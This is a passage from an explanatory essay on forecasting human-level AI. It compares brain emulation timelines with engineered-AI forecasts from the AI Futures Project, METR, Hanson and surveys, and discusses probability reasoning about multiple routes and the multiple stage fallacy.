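There are further reasons to think the late 2040s is too early, even if no other route reaches human-level AI first. Schons's endpoint is a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. That brain would have to learn, and Schons does not separately estimate how long it will take to discover the rules by which synapses change. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but know much less about how connections change over hours and days. Mapping destroys the tissue, so they cannot follow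 the same synapses through an intact brain from one day to the next. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all affect how people learn, which suggests that small errors in these rules could matter.

Testing will also take time. If a scan misses an important molecule, nobody can repeat it on the same brain, so a careful project would emulate at least one mouse brain before attempting a human one. The field is still tiny and would need to raise tens of billions of dollars. Without earlier human-level AI to help, human emulation could plausibly arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest, but it would probably take longer.

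### How the AI Futures Project dates engineered AI

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is somewhat more demanding than human-level AI.

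The group's model at first relied on METR's time horizon. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the endpoint from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, lowering the endpoint alone brings the date forward by six months.

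When a reader asked why the two forecasts were still two years apart, the AI Futures Project listed the half-month difference in doubling time first among the explicit model inputs. If doubling times stayed constant, that difference would add up to two years only after 48 doublings, far more than anyone expects to need. Much of the gap must therefore come from other inputs or from how the inputs interact. The group's model shortens the doubling time as AI improves, and forecasters disagree sharply about how strong that effect is.

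By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two more measures, and their forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

Their favourite measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an endpoint of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

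This endpoint is much easier to defend than a time horizon, because uplift measures the thing that defines the milestone. But current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which is probably an overestimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an arrival date of September 2027 for the Automated Coder, and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

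The other new measure was revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in an index of AI capabilities, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters projected future revenue and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

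Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choices.

The group also compares actual progress with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027. At the slower pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they estimated the pace at 75%.

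### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August forecast, the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. In the update, the forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

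The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team looked at internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

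Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That is a very large effect, given that AI progress also depends on computing power and faster staff do not make experiments run faster. Staff productivity also rises less than coding speed. In a simple economic model where researchers spend half their time coding, coding eight times as fast makes them only 2.8 times as productive.

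Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The forecasters therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later because progress accelerated less steeply in the remaining futures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

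This procedure relies heavily on one number. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, something unlikely may have happened, or the model or the observation may be wrong. The forecasters considered faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The observation is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

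Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI explains most of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would, by itself, speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

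He also thinks the reported productivity gains are far too high. He had earlier shown that a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work would account for an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6. But if the sevenfold figure were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models rather than go back to a much older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 in their work and only 1.10 to 1.12 in overall progress. He expects the true figure to be only a little higher.

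The OpenAI survey is a better guide than asking people how many times faster they work, because respondents had to weigh AI against something they value. However, it concerns a different company, and it compares new AI with old AI when the relevant comparison is with no AI. The speed-up from AI is probably real but smaller than 1.7, which makes a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a serious possibility, but less likely than the November update suggests. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly judges the chance to be somewhat below 50%. He also notes that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can shift the dates greatly.

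### Why one kind of forecast moves more than the other

News affects the two kinds of forecast differently. When a forecast depends on a list of requirements, good news about one requirement brings the date forward only if that requirement would have been met last, but bad news about any of them can delay it. For example, if software could trace every neuron for free tomorrow, a human emulation would still have to wait for activity data and for the rules of learning. A forecast based on a capability trend depends on a few inputs, and a change in any of them changes the date. One new estimate from one company could therefore move the forecast by more than a year within three months.

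A forecast based on a simple trend can depend on unstated steps. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns AI that automates AI research. To move from that to AI that beats top experts in law, medicine or management, developers may need data that they can collect only slowly, outside the laboratory. METR's report has no evidence on that step. If it is slow, the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is too early, even if the forecast for AI research is right.

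A chain can also give a date that is too late, because its author may include a link that someone later finds a way around. In 2023, a wiring diagram of the mouse brain seemed to require billions of dollars' worth of human proofreading, but by 2025 much of that work looked avoidable.

The published dates also depend on different conditions. Sandberg's date of 2064 is conditional on emulation arriving eventually, Schons's late 2040s on success with a much smaller brain first, and the November forecast of 2027 on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Sandberg's model leaves out help from human-level AI, though Schons doubts that AI would shorten the work much, because so much of it involves handling tissue in sequence. The gap between 2027 and 2064 is therefore not a forecast of how many years earlier engineered AI will arrive than emulation.

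## Which route have forecasters expected first, and how have those expectations fared?

Some forecasters have said which route they expect to arrive first instead of giving dates. At an Oxford conference in 2011, participants were split fairly evenly between emulation, brain-inspired AI and engineered AI. By late 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave emulation about a 1% chance of coming first. Nobody has built human-level AI by any route, but events have already tested several assumptions behind these forecasts.

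### Two early polls of experts

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the Oxford poll, which asked participants how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 thought emulation most likely, 12 a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one. If everyone had answered at random, a split at least this uneven would come up about 60% of the time.

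The poll is weak evidence even about expert opinion in 2011. Only about 41% of participants returned the form, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that some had come in groups that probably shared views. They had also published a roadmap for emulation three years earlier, so their conference may have attracted more people interested in emulation than an ordinary AI conference would. Each person circled one answer, so someone who gave emulation a 35% chance counted the same as someone who was nearly certain of it, and a quarter of the votes can't be read as a 25% probability.

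Another question asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Eight of the two dozen answers mentioned emulation, usually of an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. These participants took emulation seriously enough to treat it as a warning sign for the whole field.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled a broader group in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 responses from people at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The poll asked which research approaches might contribute the most to creating machines that can do most human jobs, and respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Respondents also chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience (42%), artificial neural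 networks (40%), faster hardware (37%), large datasets (36%) and whole brain emulation (29%).

Support for emulation varied widely between groups of respondents. Among the AGI conference participants, 46% ticked it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group supplied about two-thirds of all the ticks for emulation. Ticking it also didn't necessarily mean expecting emulation to come first, since a respondent might have thought that work on emulation would help engineers.

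Today's language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and very large datasets. Each of these was ticked by fewer than 40% of respondents. More ticked cognitive science, which has contributed much less to the design of language models. But the list did not offer the combination, and Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to make people think about what the task involves before giving a date. They found no relevant link between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave.

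### Hanson's case for emulation first

Robin Hanson made the best-known argument that emulation would arrive first, most fully in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He argued that ordinary AI was centuries away at its rate of progress then, while emulation looked possible within roughly a century.

Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, based his estimate for ordinary AI on what experts told him about their own work. For *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated until 2017, he asked people with about twenty years in a subfield what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He put his own area, reasoning with probabilities, at 5–10%, and the colleagues he asked roughly agreed. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that a program can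 reason with. Neither had noticed any acceleration.

If 5–10% of the distance takes twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. Hanson thought human-level AI would probably need human-level ability in most subfields, so it could take longer.

When surveys ask AI researchers directly about human-level AI, they usually give much earlier dates, often 40 or 50 years away. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he trusted those answers less. He said that people thinking about a distant, abstract event tend to rely on simple theories and forget the messy details, while someone who has spent twenty years on one hard problem remembers what did not work. He also pointed out that researchers give much later dates for most people losing their jobs to machines, although the two events should come close together if machines can do the work more cheaply.

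Emulation seemed nearer because it needs no theory of intelligence. Hanson compared it to moving old software to a new computer. An engineer can run the old software without understanding it by writing a program that imitates the old computer's processor. Similarly, modellers would have to understand how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, but not how billions of neurons together produce a plan or a joke. The remaining work is scanning, modelling cells and building large enough computers, and researchers can measure progress on each.

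The argument does not depend on emulation being close, because emulation could take 150 years and still come first if ordinary AI took 300. Impressive new AI programs did not worry Hanson much, because he had seen similar excitement before. In 1983 he left graduate school for Silicon Valley after reading about demonstrations that seemed to put human-level AI within reach.

### Testing the extrapolation

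Hanson's experts disagreed far more than the summary of 5–10% suggests. Wendy Hall said computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way, and Claire Cardie said language processing had come 20%. Boi Faltings said computers had passed human level twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes. Henry Kautz said they had matched people twenty years earlier and had since moved ahead. Francesca Rossi, who worked on nearly the same problems, said 10%. The last three were looking at similar programs, so they probably had different ideas of human-level ability.

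Even if every estimate had been right, extrapolating from subfields to human-level AI assumes that each subfield has to get there on its own. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's book, pointed out that the typical subfield is a poor guide if success in one can make the others obsolete. Hanson's list included both tasks that AI must master, such as vision, and strategies for building AI. The median estimate makes sense for tasks but much less for strategies, because most strategies could fail without delaying the one that works.

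Much of what has happened since fits this objection. Neural networks trained on large amounts of data replaced separate methods in vision, speech and translation, and a single language model can now translate, answer exam questions and write software. Language models picked up most everyday facts from text, so programs could use those facts without knowledge representation first having to cover its remaining 90%.

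Hanson had a general reason to doubt that this would happen. In the 2019 interview, he said that intelligence consists mostly of many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks, and that most innovation consists of many small improvements. He cited the speed and efficiency of locomotives, which improved fairly smoothly, and academic citations, only a small fraction of which go to the few most-cited papers in any field. He accepted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was an unusually large step, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

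This affects the date as well as the style of progress. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends on one big discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year until it arrives, including next year. If it depends on thousands of small steps, the wait will be close to 200 years, and the chance of success next year is almost zero. Hanson believed the second case was nearer the truth.

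He was partly right. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown fairly steadily since 2019, with no single jump accounting for most of the gain. But human-level AI could still arrive early if steady progress is fast enough. Many small improvements can also advance dozens of subfields at once, because a slightly better way to train a language model helps with law, chemistry and programming together.

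Hanson's view may still hold for the abilities that models don't yet have. Models are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that require judgment. If judgment needs separate methods for each kind of work, human-level AI won't arrive until models master the kinds that take longest, and strong results on other work will be little help in predicting when that happens.

### Would the old rate have continued?

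Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson's estimates conflicted with direct forecasts of thirty or forty years. One possible explanation was that his small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

A larger survey in 2016 made it possible to check this by asking machine learning researchers Hanson's question about their own subfields. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to both sets of answers. For example, an expert who answered 5% in 2012 implied that the whole path would take 400 years. Subtracting the twenty years already past and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372 years remaining from 2020.

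| Whose estimates | Number of people | Median years to human level, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson had suggested that the surveys differed because he asked only people with long experience. That explains much of the gap, since restricting the 2016 survey to such people raises its answer from 36 years to 142, although this leaves only eight people. The remaining factor of 2.6 must come from something else, such as whom he happened to ask or which subfields they worked in.

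The effect of experience is a reason to doubt the method. If a subfield had moved at a constant rate, estimates from newcomers and veterans would have implied the same arrival date. Newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen. But the same pattern would appear if progress had sped up, because a veteran's average includes the slow early years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

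Hanson's own notes contain the same sign. In 2012, neither Mitchell nor Shanahan had noticed acceleration. In 2015 and 2016, David Kelley saw it in data analysis, Kautz in language and Jeff Legault in robotics, and all three said it had occurred in the previous two to five years.

This kind of forecast depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant rate, it needs another 380 years. If the total distance covered instead doubles every five years, it needs about 22.

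Growth in computing power was a good reason to expect something like the second case. Computing power for AI research had grown roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's post. If that growth produced the 5%, another 372 years of progress at the same rate would require more than eighteen further thousandfold increases. That is a factor of about 10⁵⁶, which would mean far more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains. According to *AGI Timelines*, Hanson himself argued that better hardware had made most of the improvement in algorithms possible, which weakens the possible reply that AI is limited by ideas rather than computers.

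Recent progress in language processing allows a direct check. Cardie estimated that the field had come 20% of the way to human level in the two decades to 2013, or one percentage point a year. At that rate, it would now be about a third of the way there. That is hard to reconcile with models that people use to draft contracts and write software, even allowing for their remaining weaknesses.

Hanson acknowledged this limit of his method. He told AI Impacts in 2019, "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant," but he thought the regime had not changed. By then, neural networks had transformed vision and speech recognition, and the growth that produced today's language models was beginning.

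### Hanson's later position

Hanson kept to his long timeline after language models became famous. In his answer for Blaze Media's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" to come first than AI based on language models.

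His view of the order had changed more than his view of the date. He had earlier written that emulations would come before ordinary AI even if emulations took many centuries. He now gave nearly even odds on whether emulations or language models would come first, and he didn't say how likely some other kind of engineered AI was to arrive before both.

By then, his preferred evidence was the share of world income that goes to AI. It was very low and had risen very slowly, so he saw no cause for alarm. Income is a sensible measure of what AI can do in the economy, but it gives little warning. A share that has looked negligible for most of its history can go from 0.1% to 10% in two years if it grows tenfold a year.

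Hanson also became worried that innovation in general would slow. In a later blog post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he predicts that the world's population will peak in about thirty years and that its decline will then nearly halt innovation for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. This weakens his original case for emulation, because a route that needs a century of steady research is no longer a safe bet if the number of researchers keeps falling for much of that time.

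### The case for engineered AI first

The opposing argument is at least as old as Hanson's. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler argued from the history of engineering. People learned to fly without scanning birds, and submarines do not closely resemble fish. Nature showed that flight was possible and offered some inspiration, but engineers worked out the details themselves. Tyler expected machine intelligence to develop the same way and did not object to borrowing ideas from the brain.

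Aircraft designers had a theory of lift and drag to work from, which weakens the analogy. Nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence, which was why Hanson preferred copying the brain. Neither comparison accounts for machine learning, which avoids this problem. Its designers write a training procedure that finds a working program, often one they cannot explain. Engineered AI has therefore needed much less theory than Hanson assumed, and emulation has lost its main advantage.

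Tyler also criticized the comparison with emulating old software. Emulating a processor is worthwhile because the processor is simple and the programs it runs are complicated. In a brain, he argued, much of the complexity is in the small-scale machinery that an emulator would have to reproduce, and there is no clear division between hardware and software. The long failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram supports this argument.

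His economic argument has held up best. Emulation had no applications because it did not work, and a technology without applications attracts little money. A translation program that makes mistakes and a coding assistant that can handle only short tasks are still useful. Revenue from each partial success pays for the next, larger system. A model of 1% of a mouse's brain may interest neuroscientists, but it can't do work that people would pay for. Tyler named search engine companies among the organisations best placed to build intelligent machines, and Google is now one of the leading developers. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

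Defenders of emulation replied that people could at least estimate how hard it was by counting the neurons, calculating how long the scanning would take and following the price of computers. For engineered AI, nobody could say how many discoveries were still needed, or whether people could make them.

That is a fair point about planning, but it doesn't show that emulation would come first, because uncertainty about a route that looks slower makes that route more likely to come first. If emulation were certain to arrive in exactly 60 years, and engineered AI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 200, the average wait for engineered AI would be 100 years, yet it would have a 30% chance of arriving first. If engineered AI were certain to arrive in exactly 100 years, it would have no chance of arriving first.

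The estimates for emulation were also less solid than they looked, because nobody knew how much detail each neuron needs.

### The forecast on Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone submit a probability and combines the answers. It opened the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* in November 2016, a few months after Hanson's book came out. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 434 forecasters was 1.3%.

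If each route has a constant hazard rate, the 1.3% forecast means that the other routes together are about 75 times as likely as emulation to arrive in any given year. The chance that emulation ever works could be higher than 1.3%. The question closes in 2060, so the forecast may be of little use for a world in which no route succeeds before then.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In Sandberg's model, emulation has about a 20% chance of arriving by 2053, counting the runs in which it never arrives. If there is a 10% chance that no engineered or brain-inspired human-level AI arrives by then, and this is independent of whether emulation arrives, the chance that only emulation has arrived by 2053 is 2%. Raising the 10% to 20% would raise the result to 4%. The Metaculus forecast therefore looks reasonable for someone who expects engineered AI soon, but too low for someone who takes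 a delay of several decades seriously.

### Where the errors came from

Hanson's measured rate was rough, but it was not his biggest mistake. His sample was small, and the 2016 survey suggests that similarly experienced people elsewhere would have given a time less than half as long. Even at 142 years, emulation would have had a good chance of coming first, since he estimated it would take about a century.

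His choice of endpoint added to the error. He counted how far each existing subfield still had to go, although a general method could bypass many of them. Like many supporters of emulation, he also underestimated what it would require, because he treated scans and cell models as most of the problem and overlooked the unknown rules of learning.

Hanson's forecast went wrong mainly because it assumed the old rate would persist. At that rate, 5% progress in twenty years meant several centuries to go, but the assumption had little support once researchers began to report acceleration. Many other forecasters also expected AI to move too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most.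 AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts of human-level AI within a few years rely on the same assumption but could err in the other direction. They extend a recent doubling time, much as Hanson extended the progress of the 1990s and 2000s, and would be too early if that pace slowed. Their data are better than his, because they come from repeated tests of what models can do instead of experts' impressions of how far AI had come.

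Emulation became less likely to arrive first mainly because engineered AI sped up. Emulation's own timetable had little to do with it. Hanson's estimate of about a century and Sandberg's median of 2064 are both still untested.

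## Do several routes make human-level AI more likely?

A forecaster can estimate the chance that at least one route will succeed without having an opinion about which will come first. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that having many paths to superintelligence should raise our confidence that it will be reached, because researchers who reach a dead end on one path can still make progress on another. His paths included enhanced brains and better organisations, but the reasoning also applies to the three routes to human-level AI.

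The argument is strongest if the routes would fail for different reasons, and Bostrom thought that to some extent they would. Engineers might never find the ideas that engineered AI needs. He thought emulation needs much better scanning, image processing and computers, but no breakthrough in theory, so a shortage of ideas would not stop it. The contrast is weaker than he suggested, because emulation also depends on the rules of learning, which are still unknown.

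### Three routes at 30% each

Suppose each of three routes has a 30% chance of producing human-level AI by some date. If the routes are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, so at least one succeeds with probability 65.7%. If they are completely dependent, so that they all succeed or all fail, the chance of at least one success is 30%, the same as for a single route.

Now suppose that all three routes face the same obstacle, and researchers have a 50% chance of overcoming it. If they do, each route succeeds with probability 60%, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 46.8%. Every row of this table also gives each route 30%:

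| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Each route's chance if that happens | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no real obstacle) | 30% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 40% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 46.8% |
| 40% | 75% | 39.4% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

A shared obstacle also limits how much additional routes can raise the overall chance of success. Ten independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. If all ten required overcoming the same obstacle, and there were a 50% chance of overcoming it, the overall chance would be just below 50%.

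Reducing a shared obstacle can therefore help more than opening another route. In the 46.8% case, adding a fourth route like the others raises the total to 48.7%, while raising the chance of overcoming the obstacle from 50% to 60% increases the total to 56.2%. Bostrom's case for human enhancement is an example of reducing a shared obstacle. He suggested that cognitively enhanced people might be able to build machine intelligence even if we never could. But he expected genetic enhancement to have little effect on society before the middle of the century, so it matters mainly if all three routes are slow.

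### Obstacles that the routes share

The three routes' chances of success are probably partly linked. Each route has problems of its own. Poor neuron-tracing software will delay emulation, but it doesn't affect whether language models can learn good judgment. But several facts or events could hold back all three routes at once, though not equally.

A shortage of computing power would hurt engineered AI most, because its developers keep training larger models. It would matter less for emulation if very simple neuron models are enough, but it could also become the main limit on emulation if those models need much more detail.

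Funding links the routes less strongly. Private investors pay for much of engineered AI, while nonprofits such as the Allen Institute do much of the work on brain mapping and modelling. A deep recession would shrink most research budgets, but a fall in AI company valuations would not necessarily reduce the nonprofits' grants.

The effect of political limits depends on how governments write them. A treaty against building human-level AI by any method would cover all three routes. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would slow engineered AI but not brain scanning.

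Intelligence might also be harder to reproduce than researchers suppose. If human-level thought takes far more computation than current estimates suggest, engineered AI and emulation both become harder to achieve. But if the main difficulty is understanding intelligence, emulation and machine learning are less affected, because neither needs a full theory of how intelligence works.

Because of these differences, it is a simplification to assume that the three routes share one obstacle with a single probability. That assumption is still more accurate than treating the routes as independent, because a forecaster who is unsure about the world's politics or the difficulty of creating intelligence is unsure about all three routes for the same reason.

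### The multiple stage fallacy

Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of human-level AI by multiplying together the probabilities of one route's requirements and forgetting the other routes. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) criticises this mistake, among others. Its main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

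Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, saw three common mistakes in such forecasts. First, forecasters estimate the chance of passing a later stage without assuming success at the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and forecasters find it hard to allow for that surprise in advance. Second, they overlook ways around a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the argument, points out that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Third, they are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so adding stages lowers the overall estimate. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, give an overall probability of about 11%.

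Yudkowsky most harshly criticized a forecast by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had also seen only one main path to revival, scanning the preserved brain and emulating it. He thought the obvious alternative, reviving the body physically, was less than 0.1% likely. He defended the method in general because thinking through the steps guards against the usual optimism about plans. He also said businesses use it fairly successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy.

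Kaufman is right that the arithmetic is sound when every stage is necessary, so it suits emulation better than human-level AI as a whole. In the earlier example, emulation's three requirements leave it with a 12.5% chance by 2050. If engineered AI independently has a 60% chance by the same date, the chance that at least one route arrives is 1 − 0.875 × 0.4, or 65%. Reporting 12.5% as the chance of human-level AI would understate it by a factor of about five.

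Even within emulation, which requires scanning, computing power and theory, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Bostrom noted that better scanners and faster computers would let modellers copy more low-level detail and rely less on theory.

### A forecast with ten steps

The same dispute arose over a much more detailed forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and got 0.4%. They gave a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would exist in time, a 40% chance that AI could then learn quickly enough, and a 16% chance that running it would be cheap enough. These three steps alone reduce the total to 3.8%. Their target was also harder to reach than human-level AI as defined here, because it included doing nearly all valuable physical work at human cost or less.

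A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to happen together. For example, algorithms much better than the brain's would reduce the need for cheap computers. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average by requiring all five to be above average. If the quantities are independent, that gives 1 in 32, while the correct answer is 1 in 2.

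One of the paper's two writers replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, as they should. This answers the criticism that they treated the steps as independent, but not the commenter's main objection. In the example of the five quantities, each conditional probability is also 50%, so multiplying them still gives 1 in 32. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the chance that every listed step happens, which equals the chance of the outcome only if there is no other way to reach it.

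Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether they had neglected parallel paths and concluded they had not. They also described AI that first becomes excellent at AI research and then uses that ability to learn everything else. But such a path could change the odds of several steps at once, which ten separate numbers can't easily reflect in full. Their 0.4% estimate is probably much too low for their own target, and it is even less informative about software that does only cognitive work.

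Detailed scenarios encourage this mistake. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observed that people discussing one specific story about an AI catastrophe tend to miss other ways a catastrophe could happen. Critics can also reject the story for its many specific details, although the danger may not depend on them. They can respond to a detailed plan for emulating a brain in the same way. Showing that one step is unlikely to work makes that plan less likely to succeed, but other plans and other routes may not need the step.

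### Counting too many routes

Bostrom's argument can be abused in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that anyone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. People usually do this without explicit numbers, by calling the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leaving the impression that the total probability must be high.

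The number of routes depends partly on how finely someone divides them. Engineered AI could count as one route or as three: scaling language models, combining hand-designed parts, and searching automatically for a design. If the forecaster gives each of these programmes 30% and treats all five resulting routes as independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 65.7% to 83.2%, even though nothing about the research has changed. This calculation wrongly gives each part the 30% that belonged to the whole, and ignores how much the parts share, including chips, training data and many of their researchers.

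*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an overview of how to model disasters, notes that most real cases combine necessary conditions with alternatives. Human-level AI has roughly this structure, since researchers must overcome the obstacles the routes share, and then at least one route must meet all its own requirements. A forecaster should multiply probabilities for things that must all happen, and combine the chances of the routes only after accounting for what they share.

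### An earlier first arrival, with no implied order

If the routes are not completely dependent on each other, having several raises the chance of eventual success and tends to make the first success come sooner, because human-level AI arrives as soon as any one route succeeds. An emulation, by contrast, has to wait until all of its requirements are met, so extra requirements push its date back.

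For example, a single route with a 2% chance of arriving each year has a median wait of about 34 years. With three such independent routes, the chance of at least one arriving is 5.9% a year, and the median wait falls to between 11 and 12 years. If the same obstacle blocks all three for the first 20 years, both median waits grow by 20 years. The extra routes still shorten the wait by 23 years, but they don't shorten the 20-year delay.

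The chance that at least one route succeeds doesn't show which will arrive first. Three independent routes at 30% each give a 65.7% chance of at least one success, and routes at 60%, 10% and 5% give 65.8%. If the timing is otherwise similar, the three routes in the first case are equally likely to arrive first, while in the second case the 60% route usually does. Bostrom likewise wrote in his 2014 essay for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, that several paths should succeed eventually but that nobody knew which would do so first.

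### When one route is far ahead

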